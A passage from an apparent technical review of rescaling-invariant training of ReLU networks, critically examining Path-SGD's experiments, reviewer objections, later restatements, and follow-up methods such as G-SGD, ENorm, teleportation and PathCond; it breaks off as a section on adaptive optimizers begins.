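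They suggested that the cause was implicit regularisation, in which the training procedure favours some solutions over others without a penalty in the loss. Perhaps training finds solutions with a small norm, and extra units make even smaller norms possible. They supported this with a theorem about explicit weight decay. Once a network with one hidden layer has more hidden units than training examples, minimising the loss plus a weight-decay penalty is equivalent to training an infinitely wide network with a penalty on its norm. Adding units beyond that point gives the network no more freedom to overfit. But the networks that kept improving were trained without such a penalty, so the theorem explains them only if ordinary training acts like weight decay.

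Neyshabur and colleagues also tried batch conjugate gradient descent, which calculates each step from all the training examples and combines the new gradient with the previous direction. The results were "almost identical" even though this method has no noise from random batches, so that noise cannot be what kept the wide networks from overfitting. But the result gives no reason to think that the choice between these two optimizers affects test error. Both might favour simple solutions because they start from the same kind of random weights, or because simple solutions are the easiest for a wide network to reach whichever optimizer is used. Neyshabur and colleagues attributed the preference to the optimizer, arguing that most solutions with zero training error would overfit badly, but they did not sample such solutions to check.

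In their 2017 survey, Neyshabur and colleagues argue that if the optimizer causes the regularisation, different optimizers should regularise differently and so produce different test errors. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the one pair of optimizers they had compared in the width experiment did not support it. Path-SGD was their attempt to find an optimizer that tends to reach better solutions than SGD does.

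### How the comparison worked

The networks had two hidden layers of 4,000 units each. Each step used a batch of 100 images, so one epoch (a full pass through the training set) took 600 steps on MNIST, 500 on each CIFAR dataset and about 730 on SVHN. The main plots cover 100 epochs. Neyshabur and colleagues also published plots of longer runs, up to 300 epochs without dropout and 400 with it.

To choose the step size, they set aside 10,000 training images for validation and tried powers of ten from 1 down to 10⁻¹⁰. They picked the value that reached the minimum validation error fastest, then used it to train on the full training set. This rule favours speed, so it could pass over a smaller step size that takes longer but ends at a lower error. The grid is also coarse, so the best step size could be about three times larger or smaller than the nearest value tried, and this may affect the three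 optimizers differently.

The SGD in this comparison was simpler than the version in the width experiment.

| Setting | Width experiment, 2014 | Path-SGD comparison, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | One, with 4 to about 4,000 units | Two, with 4,000 units each |
| Images | Reduced to 100 pixels | Full size |
| Step size | 0.1 at first, then 1% smaller after every epoch | One power of ten, chosen by validation error |
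| Momentum | 0.5 at first, rising to 0.9 | None mentioned |
| Batch size | 100 | 100 |
| Repeated runs | Five, for the runs on 2,000 images | None mentioned |

Each network started with either balanced weights, where the norm of each unit's incoming weights was about 1, or unbalanced weights. To make the unbalanced weights, Neyshabur and colleagues started with the balanced ones and picked a hidden unit at random 2,000 times, with replacement. Each time, they rescaled the unit by 10c, where c was a new draw from a log-normal distribution.

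They drew units with replacement, so they rescaled about 1,770 different units, or 22% of the 8,000, and about 210 of these more than once. They do not give the parameters of the log-normal distribution. If the logarithm of c had mean 0 and standard deviation 1, half of the factors were above 10, about 95% were between 1.4 and 71, and only about 1% were below 1. A unit drawn twice would be rescaled by the product of its two factors, typically about 100.

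### Unbalanced starts

SGD and AdaGrad often had training and test errors too high to appear in the plots when they began from the unbalanced starts. The plots of training error without dropout stop at 20% for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, 10% for CIFAR-100 and 2% for MNIST. Neyshabur and colleagues did not plot the unbalanced runs with dropout because the results were very poor.

Path-SGD produced exactly the same curves from the balanced and unbalanced starts. Its invariance had already been proved, but a computer's rounding errors could have grown over tens of thousands of steps. In these runs, they did not grow enough to matter.

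This part of the experiment is strong evidence about training. The two starts compute the same function, and the optimizer and data are the same. Only the scale of the weights differs, so it must be what made SGD and AdaGrad fail.

The likely mechanism for SGD is that units of very different scales need different step sizes. For a unit rescaled by 100, a step size small enough for the outgoing weights is about 10,000 times too small for an ordinary unit. With that step size, the 60,000 steps in 100 epochs on MNIST would move an ordinary unit's weights about as far as six steps normally would, and most of the learning would happen in the outgoing weights of the few hundred most strongly rescaled units.

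AdaGrad's steps for the same unit's outgoing weights are still 100 times too large. A typical weight between the two hidden layers shrinks from about 0.016 to 0.00016, but AdaGrad's first step for it stays the same size.

Tuning may also have contributed to the failure. Neyshabur and colleagues write that they chose the step size "for each dataset", but don't say whether they chose it again for the unbalanced start. If they reused a value that suited the balanced start, it was far too large for the unbalanced one and caused some of the failure. Tuning the step size separately would probably have helped SGD, but it could not have removed the conflict between units of different scale.

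None of this is evidence about generalisation, because a network that cannot fit its training images will usually do badly on new ones too, whatever kind of solution its optimizer tends to find. With a milder rescaling, SGD might have reached the same training loss from both starts, and any difference in test error would then have been a difference in generalisation caused by the scale of the weights alone. In the small example with two inputs, SGD fitted the training example from three rescaling-equivalent starts and learned three different functions. The 2015 rescaling was too severe to show whether the same happens in a large network.

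### Balanced starts

Neyshabur and colleagues published their results as curves, with no table of final errors. The table below gives the approximate range of errors each plot covers, as a rough guide to how well the networks did from balanced starts.

| Dataset | Training error, no dropout | Test error, no dropout | Training error, dropout | Test error, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0–20% | 40–60% | 0–40% | 35–55% |
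| CIFAR-100 | 0–10% | 65–85% | 0–80% | 60–80% |
| MNIST | 0–2% | 1.5–3.5% | 0–8% | 1.5–3.5% |
| SVHN | 0–20% | 14–20% | 0–40% | 12–18% |

The paper reports that, without dropout, Path-SGD often reached a given loss, training error or test error in fewer epochs than SGD and AdaGrad. Its final test error was sometimes considerably lower. The exception was CIFAR-100, where SGD ended slightly ahead. With dropout, Path-SGD converged much faster on every dataset except MNIST, and the paper reports that it also did better on the test images, without naming an exception.

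These are the runs that bear on generalisation, because all three optimizers could train the networks. Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that Path-SGD can reach solutions that generalise better "even when the training error is zero", and they referred readers to the longer runs for a clearer view. This is the right kind of comparison because every training error is zero.

The comparison is not fully matched, however. Cross-entropy keeps falling after training error reaches zero, and Path-SGD was often faster, so it may also have had a lower loss at any given epoch. The paper does not mention the altered loss from the width experiment, which would have given every run the same end point, a loss of exactly zero. A fairer comparison could use the same runs but choose a training loss, find the epoch at which each optimizer first reached it, and compare the test errors at those epochs.

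The runs with dropout are even harder to interpret. Their plots of training error extend two to eight times as high as those without dropout, which suggests that the networks took longer to fit the data. If SGD and AdaGrad had not finished training after 100 epochs, an optimizer that converged much faster would have had a lower test error for that reason alone. The extension to 400 epochs reduces this problem but does not guarantee that the final losses were equal.

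#### What else differed between Path-SGD and SGD

Even a clear advantage in test error for Path-SGD would not have shown that rescaling invariance was the cause, because Path-SGD also distributes its updates across the layers very differently from SGD when training begins from a balanced start.

Path-SGD divides each weight's gradient by A × B, where A is the sum for the paths leading to the weight and B is the sum for the paths leading on from it. In the balanced networks, A is about 1 at every unit. With ten classes, B is 1 at the outputs but only about 10/4,000, or 0.0025, at a unit in either hidden layer. At the same nominal step size, Path-SGD's first steps are therefore about the same size as SGD's in the last layer of weights and about 400 times larger in the first two layers. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, they are about 40 times larger in those two layers.

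No single step size for SGD can reproduce this difference between layers. Kunin and colleagues later found that some networks learn from fewer examples when their first layer learns faster, so the difference could have affected test error by itself. SGD with a separate fixed step size for each layer would have been a useful control, because it can match the layers' relative learning speeds at the start of Path-SGD training without being rescaling-invariant.

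Path-SGD also takes smaller steps as the weights grow. If every weight in these networks doubled, each factor γ would become 16 times larger, because it contains the squares of two other weights on each path. SGD kept a fixed step size. Some of Path-SGD's advantage could therefore have come from gradually reducing the step size, which can also be done with SGD.

Another useful control would have been to rescale the weights once and then train with ordinary SGD, as Lebeurrier and colleagues did in 2026. This would have separated the benefit of well-scaled starting weights from the benefit of using an update that is invariant to rescaling throughout training.

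#### Repeated runs

Neither the preprint nor the final paper mentions repeated runs or gives error bars. Two runs of the same optimizer with different random weights and batches generally end with somewhat different test errors, so a single pair of curves cannot show whether a small gap comes from the optimizers or from chance. This matters most on MNIST, where the whole plot of test error spans two percentage points, or 200 of the 10,000 test images. SGD's slight lead on CIFAR-100 could also be due to chance.

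The comparison covers four datasets, each with and without dropout, and most of the reported differences favour Path-SGD. This is some evidence that the differences are not due to chance alone. But all eight settings use the same architecture, batch size and tuning protocol, and if any of these put SGD at a disadvantage, that could have produced the same pattern.

### The reviewers and the authors' reply

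Five anonymous reviewers assessed the paper for the machine-learning conference NIPS, which published their comments with a reply from Neyshabur and colleagues. Several reviewers liked the idea but criticised the experiments. The table shows their main objections alongside the reply and the final paper.

| Objection | Reply | Final paper |
|---|---|---|
| Plotting error against epochs hides the extra cost of each Path-SGD step | About 1% more computation with batches of 100, and about 5% more time in practice | Plots still use epochs |
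| No comparison with momentum, a step-size schedule or other adaptive optimizers | SGD and AdaGrad are widely used, and Path-SGD can use momentum too | Same two baselines |
| No deeper or convolutional networks | Experiments on both are running and will appear in the final version | No such experiments |
| Improvements in test error are small from good starts | Path-SGD "often achieves a better final test error" | Same claim, with the exception for CIFAR-100 |
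| No discussion of the natural gradient | Path-SGD is an approximation to it that ignores the data | Short discussion added |

The reply largely answers the first objection. In theory, Path-SGD's extra pass on a single artificial input adds 1% to the computation with batches of 100 and 0.1% with batches of 1,000. The measured increase was 5%, because a graphics processor handles a single input less efficiently than a full batch, and the authors expected better code to reduce it. At 5%, 100 epochs of Path-SGD take as long as 105 epochs of SGD, which would hardly change a plot in which one method is much faster. One reviewer raised their score after reading the reply but still thought the paper was not ready for publication without plots of test error against time. The objection matters little for the question of generalisation, because the time an optimizer takes to reach a given training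 loss does not affect its test error at that loss.

The missing baselines are more serious. One reviewer asked for momentum and a shrinking step size, both of which Neyshabur and Srebro had used in the width experiment. Path-SGD could use momentum too, but it might not keep its advantage if both methods did. Another reviewer asked about RMSprop and Adadelta, which, like Adam, scale each weight's step by a running average of its squared gradients. The same reviewer asked about batch normalisation, which might reduce the effect of badly scaled weights without a new optimizer.

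The use of fully connected networks also limits how far the results apply in practice. A reviewer thought the test errors were poor in absolute terms and suggested that these networks were the cause. On CIFAR-10, the plots of test error without dropout start at 40%, whereas the better of SGD and Adam reached 6.6% in Bernstein and colleagues' later experiments with Madam. An optimizer's bias towards certain solutions might matter more in a fully connected network, which has to learn from the data that neighbouring pixels belong together, than in a convolutional network, which has this built in. Neyshabur and colleagues replied that many fields, such as speech recognition and language modelling, did not rely on convolutional networks. That was a fair point in 2015, but all four of their datasets consisted of images.

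They had promised results for convolutional networks and for networks with more than ten layers. The final paper says only that they "expect" Path-SGD to help in very deep convolutional networks, and it calls the results so far a proof of concept. Two reviewers had suggested that deeper networks would be a better test, and one of them reasoned that longer paths should increase Path-SGD's advantage. The paper does not test that prediction.

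One reviewer called Path-SGD's test-set margin "slim" once the network had a proper start, and found a large gap from unbalanced starts unsurprising because Path-SGD was designed for them. Another called the gains over SGD and AdaGrad very marginal. A third, more favourable reviewer counted better generalisation on half of the datasets. The reviewers were therefore least impressed by the runs from proper starts, which matter most for generalisation. The reply to the reviews contains no final error rates or repeated runs that could have settled how large the differences were.

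### The 2017 restatement

Neyshabur and colleagues wrote in the 2015 paper that their plots of test error "could also imply" that Path-SGD's implicit regularisation leads to solutions that generalise better. In their 2017 survey, they wrote that the plots "demonstrate" this. The survey combines material from earlier papers and reports no new comparison of the three optimizers.

The survey also has only one set of plots per dataset, while the 2015 paper has plots for all four datasets both with and without dropout. According to the survey's text, the runs on CIFAR-100 and SVHN used dropout, but according to the caption, none of the runs did. The text is almost certainly right, because the survey's plots for those two datasets cover the same ranges of error as the 2015 plots with dropout, and its plots for the other two match the 2015 plots without dropout.

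For CIFAR-100, this choice leaves out the one setting in which the 2015 paper reported a lower test error for SGD. The survey also omits the sentence about that exception. Someone who read only the survey would think that Path-SGD had the advantage on every dataset and, if they trusted the caption, that this was true without dropout.

In his thesis, also from 2017, Neyshabur keeps the cautious wording "could also imply" but leaves out the exception for CIFAR-100. In the introduction he states without qualification that Path-SGD achieves better generalisation error than SGD in fully connected networks.

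The survey makes the stronger claim that changing the optimizer can improve generalisation without affecting the quality of optimisation. To support this, the optimizers would have to reach the same training loss and differ in test error by more than repeated runs of one optimizer do. In the 2015 experiment, Path-SGD often reduced the loss faster, the final losses were not deliberately matched, and no runs were repeated to measure how much test error varies by chance. The results are compatible with the survey's claim, but they justify only the weaker wording used in 2015.

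## Later experiments with rescaling-aware training

The 2015 comparison reported no repeated runs and used SGD without momentum or a shrinking step size. Later researchers tried rescaling-aware methods on convolutional and recurrent networks, often averaging over three or five runs. Some methods, like Path-SGD, change the optimizer's update. Others keep ordinary SGD but rescale the weights, without changing the network's function, to values from which SGD should train better. With either kind, a lower test error can come from faster training, a solution that generalises better, or a poorly tuned baseline.

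### Path-SGD in recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time. Its hidden units feed their outputs back into the same layer for the next item, using the same weights at every step, so each unit needs a single rescaling factor for the whole sequence. Neyshabur, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Path-Normalized Optimization of Recurrent Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, prove that rescaling then multiplies the weight from unit k to unit j by cⱼ/cₖ, where cⱼ and cₖ are the two units' factors. Rescaling therefore cannot change a weight that connects a unit to itself, because the two factors are equal.

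These self-connections can make training unstable. Suppose a signal enters a unit through a weight of 1, passes 100 times through a self-connection with weight 1.1, and leaves through another weight of 1. The path value, which is the product of these weights, is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. If G is the gradient with respect to the output, the gradient for the self-connection is 100 × 1.1⁹⁹ × G, so SGD with learning rate η takes a step of about 1.25 million ηG. The simpler version of recurrent Path-SGD divides the gradient by 100 × 1.1¹⁹⁸, so its step is about 0.00008ηG.

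Neyshabur and colleagues report that ReLU recurrent networks were significantly easier to train with Path-SGD than with SGD on several datasets with long-term dependencies, even when SGD began from specially designed starting weights. This result concerns training, not the generalisation gap. It also doesn't show that rescaling invariance caused the improvement. In the example above, which involves no rescaling, Path-SGD's step is billions of times smaller than SGD's, and that alone could prevent an explosion.

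### G-SGD on deep image classifiers

Meng and colleagues tested G-SGD, which trains the values of independent paths, on two 34-layer convolutional networks. One was a residual network, or ResNet, in which skip connections carry signals past some layers, and the other was a plain network without skip connections. The table gives the test error in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Network | Dataset | SGD | G-SGD |
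|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 34 layers | CIFAR-10 | 7.76 ± 0.17 | 7.00 ± 0.10 |
| Plain, 34 layers | CIFAR-100 | 36.41 ± 0.54 | 30.74 ± 0.29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 7.13 ± 0.22 | 6.66 ± 0.13 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 28.60 ± 0.26 | 27.74 ± 0.06 |

If the ± values are standard deviations, none of these differences is likely to be due to chance. But ResNet-34 trained with G-SGD also had the lowest training loss on both datasets, so better optimisation may account for some or all of the improvement in test error.

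Both optimizers started with a step size of 1.0, which was divided by ten after 32,000 and 48,000 of the 64,000 steps. Sharing a step size does not make the comparison fair, because SGD applies it to weights and G-SGD applies it to path values. Meng and colleagues note that the size of the skeleton weights, which they set to 1, affects the scale of G-SGD's step size. They did not search for either optimizer's best step size in this experiment.

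The runs in the table used no weight decay. In a separate experiment, Meng and colleagues tried 12 strengths each of weight decay for SGD and a penalty on basis paths for G-SGD. They chose the strengths on CIFAR-10 validation images and reused them for CIFAR-100. For ResNet-34, SGD's test error fell to 5.71% on CIFAR-10 and 25.61% on CIFAR-100, compared with 5.33% and 24.80% for G-SGD. G-SGD kept most of its lead, but adding weight decay to SGD lowered the error about three times as much as switching to G-SGD had in the runs without weight decay.

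#### Batch normalisation and the fixed weights

Residual networks normally apply batch normalisation before the ReLU, so they lack the symmetry for which Meng and colleagues designed G-SGD. For these networks, the researchers used an approximation that assumes the signals entering a layer have mean 0 and variance 1, which makes the standard deviation of a unit's input sum roughly equal to the norm of its incoming weights. They then multiplied each weight's gradient by that norm before converting it into gradients for path values. The assumption is rough because a ReLU's outputs are never negative, so their mean is above 0 unless the unit is always off.

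The plain network gained most from G-SGD. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the ResNet's skip connections, which prevent rescaling across blocks and leave less for G-SGD to correct. The fixed skeleton weights may also explain the difference. In a fully connected network with layers of equal width, the skeleton joins each unit to the same-numbered unit in the next layer. G-SGD holds these weights at 1 in every layer after the first, which gives signals a direct route through the network, somewhat as skip connections do. However, changing the signs of the skeleton weights did not affect the results, which counts against this explanation. A better test would be to train with SGD while holding the same weights at 1.

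#### Width and the comparison with Path-SGD

Meng and colleagues also trained networks with two hidden layers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. As the layers grew from 8 to 1,024 units, G-SGD's advantage over SGD shrank. They attribute this to the ratio of hidden units to weights, which falls from 3.0% to 0.2%. (They report half these values because they count only one of the two hidden layers.) But wider networks are often easier to train, which would also narrow the gap between optimizers. The step size could also matter, since both optimizers used 0.01 at every width.

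In their comparison with Path-SGD, they did tune each optimizer's step size, searching powers of ten from 1 down to 10⁻¹⁰. The networks had five hidden layers of 64 units and were trained from balanced weights on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Path-SGD matched or beat SGD in both training loss and test accuracy, and G-SGD outperformed both. This is the fairest of their comparisons, but it covers only small networks, and G-SGD also had the lowest training loss.

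### Rebalancing after every step

In *Equi-normalization of Neural Networks*, Stock, Graham and colleagues (2019) keep SGD but rebalance the weights after each step. Their method, ENorm, makes the norms of each hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights equal, which minimises the unit's weight-decay penalty. For example, norms of 10 and 0.1 both become 1.

In a deeper network, balancing one unit unbalances its neighbours, so ENorm works through the layers in repeated cycles. For example, SGD diverged with the chain of weights (100, 0.0001, 100). Balancing the first hidden unit changes these weights to (0.1, 0.1, 100), and balancing the second gives (0.1, 3.16, 3.16). Another cycle gives (0.56, 1.33, 1.33), and further cycles bring the weights closer to (1, 1, 1). Stock and colleagues prove that the cycles converge to the one set of rescaling-equivalent weights with the smallest weight-decay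 penalty, provided every hidden unit has at least one nonzero incoming weight and one nonzero outgoing weight.

Balancing the weights completely before every SGD step would make training rescaling-invariant, because all rescaling-equivalent weights would lead to the same balanced weights. By default, Stock and colleagues run one balancing cycle after each step. They also rescale the stored momentum, which would otherwise have the wrong proportions for the new weights.

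#### Results on CIFAR-10

The main comparison on CIFAR-10 used a fully convolutional network, trained for 128 epochs with momentum, weight decay and a shrinking step size. Stock and colleagues used held-out images to choose the initial step size from 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and averaged results over five runs. One alternative they tested was group normalisation, which standardises signals within groups of channels for each image and so doesn't depend on the batch.

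| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| No normalisation between layers | 88.94% |
| ENorm | 89.31% |
| Batch normalisation | 90.32% |
| Group normalisation | 90.36% |
| ENorm with batch normalisation | 91.35% |

ENorm alone improved accuracy by 0.37 percentage points, about a quarter of the gain from batch normalisation. The improvement depended on an extra setting, c, the ratio of each unit's outgoing norm to its incoming norm. The result in the table uses c = 1.2. With equal norms (c = 1), accuracy was 86.98%, two points below the baseline, and with c = 0.8 it was 79.88%. These are test accuracies, so the best of several ENorm settings was compared with a single baseline.

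The effect of c fits the findings of Kunin and colleagues, who saw benefits when outgoing weights were larger than incoming ones. Larger outgoing weights also helped here, while larger incoming weights hurt. Stock and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that larger weights in later layers may compensate for the part of the signal each ReLU removes.

The best result, 91.35%, came from combining ENorm with batch normalisation. In this combination, ENorm's rescaling generally changes the function the network computes, because batch normalisation cancels the change in scale of a unit's incoming weights but not the change in its outgoing ones. ENorm may therefore be acting as a kind of regularisation. The exact figure is uncertain, because the paper gives 91.85% for the same configuration in its comparison of settings.

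In fully connected networks, ENorm on its own beat both batch and group normalisation at every depth tested, again with c = 1.2. Stock and colleagues chose from six step sizes and averaged five runs, so one bad run or a clearly unsuitable step size is unlikely to explain the result.

They also tried Path-SGD but left out its results because of "poor performance". The range of step sizes may have been the problem. In their experiment on compressing and reconstructing MNIST digits, they searched 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. With their starting weights, Path-SGD's factors γ range from about 100 to 3,300 in that network, so its first steps are that many times smaller than SGD's at the same nominal step size. If they searched the same three values for Path-SGD, they probably missed the best one.

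#### Results on ImageNet

Stock and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on ImageNet for 90 epochs. The table gives test accuracy in per cent at four batch sizes.

| Method | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation between layers | 66.20 | 68.60 | 69.20 | 69.58 |
| Batch normalisation | 68.01 | 69.38 | 70.83 | 71.37 |
| Group normalisation | 68.94 | 68.90 | 70.69 | 70.64 |
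| ENorm | 69.70 | 70.10 | 71.03 | 71.14 |

ENorm did better than batch normalisation with small batches, which give noisy estimates of the mean and variance. At a batch size of 64, batch and group normalisation learned faster, but ENorm ended with higher test accuracy and overfitted the training images less. Its higher accuracy therefore cannot be due to faster training.

ENorm had higher test accuracy than the unnormalised network, but it also fitted the training data more closely and overfitted more. Stock and colleagues used step sizes from a standard rule without tuning them for the unnormalised network, so the baseline may have been weak. Each accuracy is the median over the last five epochs, which smooths out fluctuations within a run but does not show how much separate runs would differ.

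ENorm gave unsatisfactory results on a 50-layer residual network. ENorm needs skip connections with trainable weights, because a fixed skip connection ties together the scales of the units at its two ends. Stock and colleagues found the 50-layer network hard to train with trainable skip connections and without batch normalisation.

### Moving to a steeper point

Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry Teleportation for Accelerated Optimization*, also move the weights between equivalent points, but they look for the point with the largest gradient. They call this move teleportation, and ordinary training then continues from the new point.

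*Improving Learning to Optimize Using Parameter Symmetries* (2025) sets out the standard inequality behind the argument for teleportation. If the curvature of the loss never exceeds K and the step size η is at most 1/K, one step of gradient descent lowers the loss by at least η/2 times the squared norm of the gradient. A larger gradient therefore raises the minimum decrease guaranteed for the next step.

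Teleportation is also connected to Newton's method. Let g be the gradient and H the Hessian. The squared gradient norm grows fastest in the direction 2Hg. At the steepest point among all points with the same loss, this direction must be parallel to g, since otherwise moving along the level set would increase the norm. So Hg is a multiple of g, and if H is invertible, so is the Newton direction H⁻¹g. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimizers for large models, points out that the result assumes a strictly convex loss and leaves the step size unknown. The loss of a ReLU network is not strictly convex, because it stays constant under rescaling.

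Weight rescaling has no steepest point. In the two-weight network with target 2, the gradient norm is √2 at (1, 1), 10 at (10, 0.1) and 100 at (100, 0.01), and it grows without limit as the weights become more unbalanced. The gradient norm in this example is proportional to the weight norm, so teleportation increases the weight norm, whereas ENorm reduces it. Lebeurrier and colleagues likewise find that, on toy examples, the smallest weight norm, the smallest gradient norm and the best-conditioned Hessian all occur at the same equivalent point.

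The inequality is still correct, but rescaling also raises the curvature, which is why SGD overshot from (10, 0.1). So teleportation can help only if one limits the rescaling or adjusts the step size to the new curvature.

Zhao and colleagues report faster convergence for gradient descent and AdaGrad on test functions, regression problems and MNIST. *Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries* (2023) proves, among other theoretical results, that SGD with teleportation reaches a region of stationary points, where the gradient is zero. The survey by Zhao and colleagues reports that the final networks generalised better in later experiments where teleportation points were chosen by the curvature or sharpness of the loss. Since teleportation leaves the network's function unchanged, any improvement in test error must come from the training that follows it.

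### Rescaling once before training

PathCond, the method of Lebeurrier and colleagues, rescales the starting weights and then trains with ordinary SGD, the control that the 2015 comparison lacked.

PathCond is designed to make the path kernel as close as possible to a multiple of the identity matrix. The path kernel is the matrix that turns gradients for path values into changes in those values. If it were a multiple of the identity, gradient flow on the weights would initially change the path values in the direction of steepest descent. The full kernel has a row for every path, and an 18-layer residual network has about 10⁵³ paths. Lebeurrier and colleagues therefore use only the diagonal of a smaller matrix, which has one row per weight and the same nonzero eigenvalues as the full kernel.

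Each diagonal entry is Path-SGD's factor γ for one weight. PathCond uses the rescaling that minimises the ratio of the arithmetic mean of these factors to their geometric mean. This ratio is smallest when all the factors are equal. If the rescaling makes them equal, SGD's first step is a Path-SGD step with a different step size. In the two-weight network at (10, 0.1), the factors are 0.01 and 100. Rescaling to (1, 1) makes both factors 1, so PathCond and ENorm give the same point here.

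The method solves a quadratic equation for each hidden unit in turn. Ten rounds took between 22% and 103% as long as one training epoch. For a fully connected network, the first five rounds achieved about 90% of the possible improvement in the criterion. Ten rounds achieved only 20–30% of it for the convolutional networks, so the experiments on those networks tested partial rescaling.

#### Speed in fully connected networks

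Lebeurrier and colleagues trained networks with layers of 500 units on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, using SGD with a fixed step size of 0.001, and averaged the results over three runs. With PathCond, the networks needed up to 1.5 times fewer epochs to reach 99% training accuracy, while ENorm gave no speed-up. The gain from PathCond was largest with three hidden layers and smaller in deeper networks.

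These networks had batch normalisation after each hidden layer, so the scale of a unit's incoming weights affected how fast those weights changed direction but not what the unit computed. At the start of training, units in the same layer are statistically alike and should get similar rescaling factors. PathCond therefore acts here much like a separate step size for each layer. The authors tested other step sizes and found the largest gains at small values and no clear advantage at large ones. They write in the appendix that performance "degrades at larger learning rates", because unstable training outweighs the benefit of a better start.

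Averaged over three runs, PathCond also lowered the final training loss of networks that compress and reconstruct MNIST digits. The improvement was greater when the layers differed more in width, as the theory predicts. In another test, PathCond sped up training even with GELU, a smooth activation for which rescaling only approximately preserves the function, so the benefit does not depend on starting from exactly the same function.

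#### The gain in test accuracy

The evidence on generalisation comes from the convolutional architecture that Stock and colleagues used, which Lebeurrier and colleagues trained for 128 epochs with a step size of 0.001. The best test accuracy was 80% with PathCond and 77% with either ENorm or unmodified SGD. PathCond came close to its best training accuracy about 20 epochs earlier than the other two methods, but they had time to catch up. The three-point difference at this step size may therefore reflect a real difference in generalisation.

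The PathCond experiment does not show that PathCond beats well-tuned SGD. With nearly the same architecture and the same number of epochs, Stock and colleagues' unnormalised baseline reached 88.94%, almost nine points above PathCond's result. Their training also used momentum, weight decay, a shrinking step size, and random crops and reflections of the images, so the step size alone may not explain the difference. But the smallest initial step size they considered was 0.01 with momentum of 0.9, which moves the weights about as far as a step size of 0.1 without momentum, or 100 times the step size in the PathCond experiment.

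Lebeurrier and colleagues ran additional experiments with step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.01 and report that PathCond's results converge to the baseline's as the step size grows. The gain in test accuracy is therefore limited to small step sizes, and it would probably disappear if each method used its best step size. PathCond could still help someone who must train with a very small step size.

ENorm may also have been at a disadvantage in this comparison because Lebeurrier and colleagues set c = 1. On this architecture, Stock and colleagues had obtained 86.98% with c = 1 and 89.31% with c = 1.2.

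### When rescaling cannot improve conditioning

Gradient descent is slow when the loss curves much more steeply in some directions than in others. The condition number, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian divided by the smallest positive one, measures this difference. Sareen and colleagues show when rescaling can reduce the condition number. If we multiply all the incoming weights by λ in a network with one hidden layer and divide the outgoing weights by λ, the curvature among the incoming weights is divided by λ² and the curvature among the outgoing weights is multiplied by λ². The Hessian entries that couple the two groups do not change.

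Suppose each group has one weight, the curvatures are 100 and 1, and the weights are not coupled. Setting λ² = 10 makes both curvatures 10 and lowers the condition number from 100 to 1. Sareen and colleagues identify two cases in which rescaling has little or no effect.

If the steepest and flattest directions both lie among a unit's incoming weights, rescaling the unit changes both curvatures by the same factor. For example, if one input pixel varies ten times as much as another, the loss may curve 100 times as sharply for the first pixel's weight as for the second's, and rescaling doesn't change that ratio. Adam and AdaGrad can compensate for the difference because they give each weight its own step size.

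Strong coupling causes the other failure. Suppose both weights have a curvature of 2 and the coupling between them is 1.9. The eigenvalues are 3.9 and 0.1, so the condition number is 39. Rescaling by λ leaves the product of the eigenvalues at 0.39 and changes their sum to 2(λ² + 1/λ²), which is smallest at λ = 1. Rescaling therefore cannot bring the condition number below 39, and the valley remains long and narrow.

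Sareen and colleagues measured how many weights each main curvature direction involves in three small trained networks, to see how much rescaling could help in practice. The directions, especially the steepest, were concentrated on fewer weights than random directions would be. This leaves some room for rescaling to help, but doesn't guarantee that it will, because the steepest and flattest directions may still involve the same group of weights.

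### Why ordinary networks seldom need rescaling

Standard starting weights already avoid most of the imbalance that rescaling-aware methods correct, because they give every unit in a layer about the same incoming norm. They therefore don't produce the random differences between units that made SGD fail in 2015. Lebeurrier and colleagues calculate the remaining imbalance for standard weights with an average squared incoming norm of 1, in a network whose layers all have width n. The average factor γ for a weight in layer k is 1 + k/n, counting layers from zero and including paths that start at biases. With ten layers of 500 units, this average ranges only from 1 to about 1.02, so there is almost no imbalance for PathCond to correct.

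Differences between layers remain when the widths vary. The last layer of a classifier is usually much narrower than the others, which caused the large differences in γ in the 2015 networks. PathCond's benefit in shallow classifiers probably has the same cause, and it shrinks with depth because more of the layers in a deeper network have equal width.

Batch normalisation removes another part of the problem by cancelling the scale of a unit's incoming weights, so bad scaling cannot make the signals grow from layer to layer. It also partly corrects the scale during training. Incoming weights that are too small have large gradients, so they grow until the steps become moderate. Weights that are too large change direction slowly, but weight decay gradually shrinks them, and standard starting weights make this problem less likely. Zhao and colleagues note in their survey that layer, group and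 weight normalisation have similar scaling symmetries.

Some rescaling symmetries survive in the attention layers of Transformers. These layers compare pieces of text by multiplying the outputs of two weight matrices, the query and key matrices. Doubling one and halving the other leaves the comparison unchanged, and the survey shows that inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between them does too. The value and output matrices have a similar symmetry. Normalising the layer's input removes neither symmetry, and Kim's experiment with AdamW shows that a badly scaled language model can still be worse after 5,000 more steps. Low-rank fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model by adding a product BA of two small matrices to a large fixed one, also has the symmetry. B usually starts at zero, so multiplying A by 10 does not change the initial function. But it makes the first change to the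 product 100 times larger under SGD and ten times larger under Adam, so the starting scale of A affects the effective step size.

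## Optimizer comparisons with careful tuning

Several of the gains in the rescaling experiments may have come from baselines with badly chosen step sizes. The same problem affects the larger dispute over whether adaptive methods such as AdaGrad and Adam generalise worse than SGD. Researchers have tested the effect of tuning much more thoroughly for these methods, because so many people train networks with Adam.

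### The 2017 case against adaptive methods

Wilson and colleagues made their case with an artificial problem and four experiments. In the problem, a linear model learns to predict labels of 1 and −1 by minimising squared error. Each example's first feature equals its label, and its next two features always equal 1. Each example labelled 1 also has one feature that occurs in no other example, and each example labelled −1 has five such features. Only the first feature helps to classify new examples.

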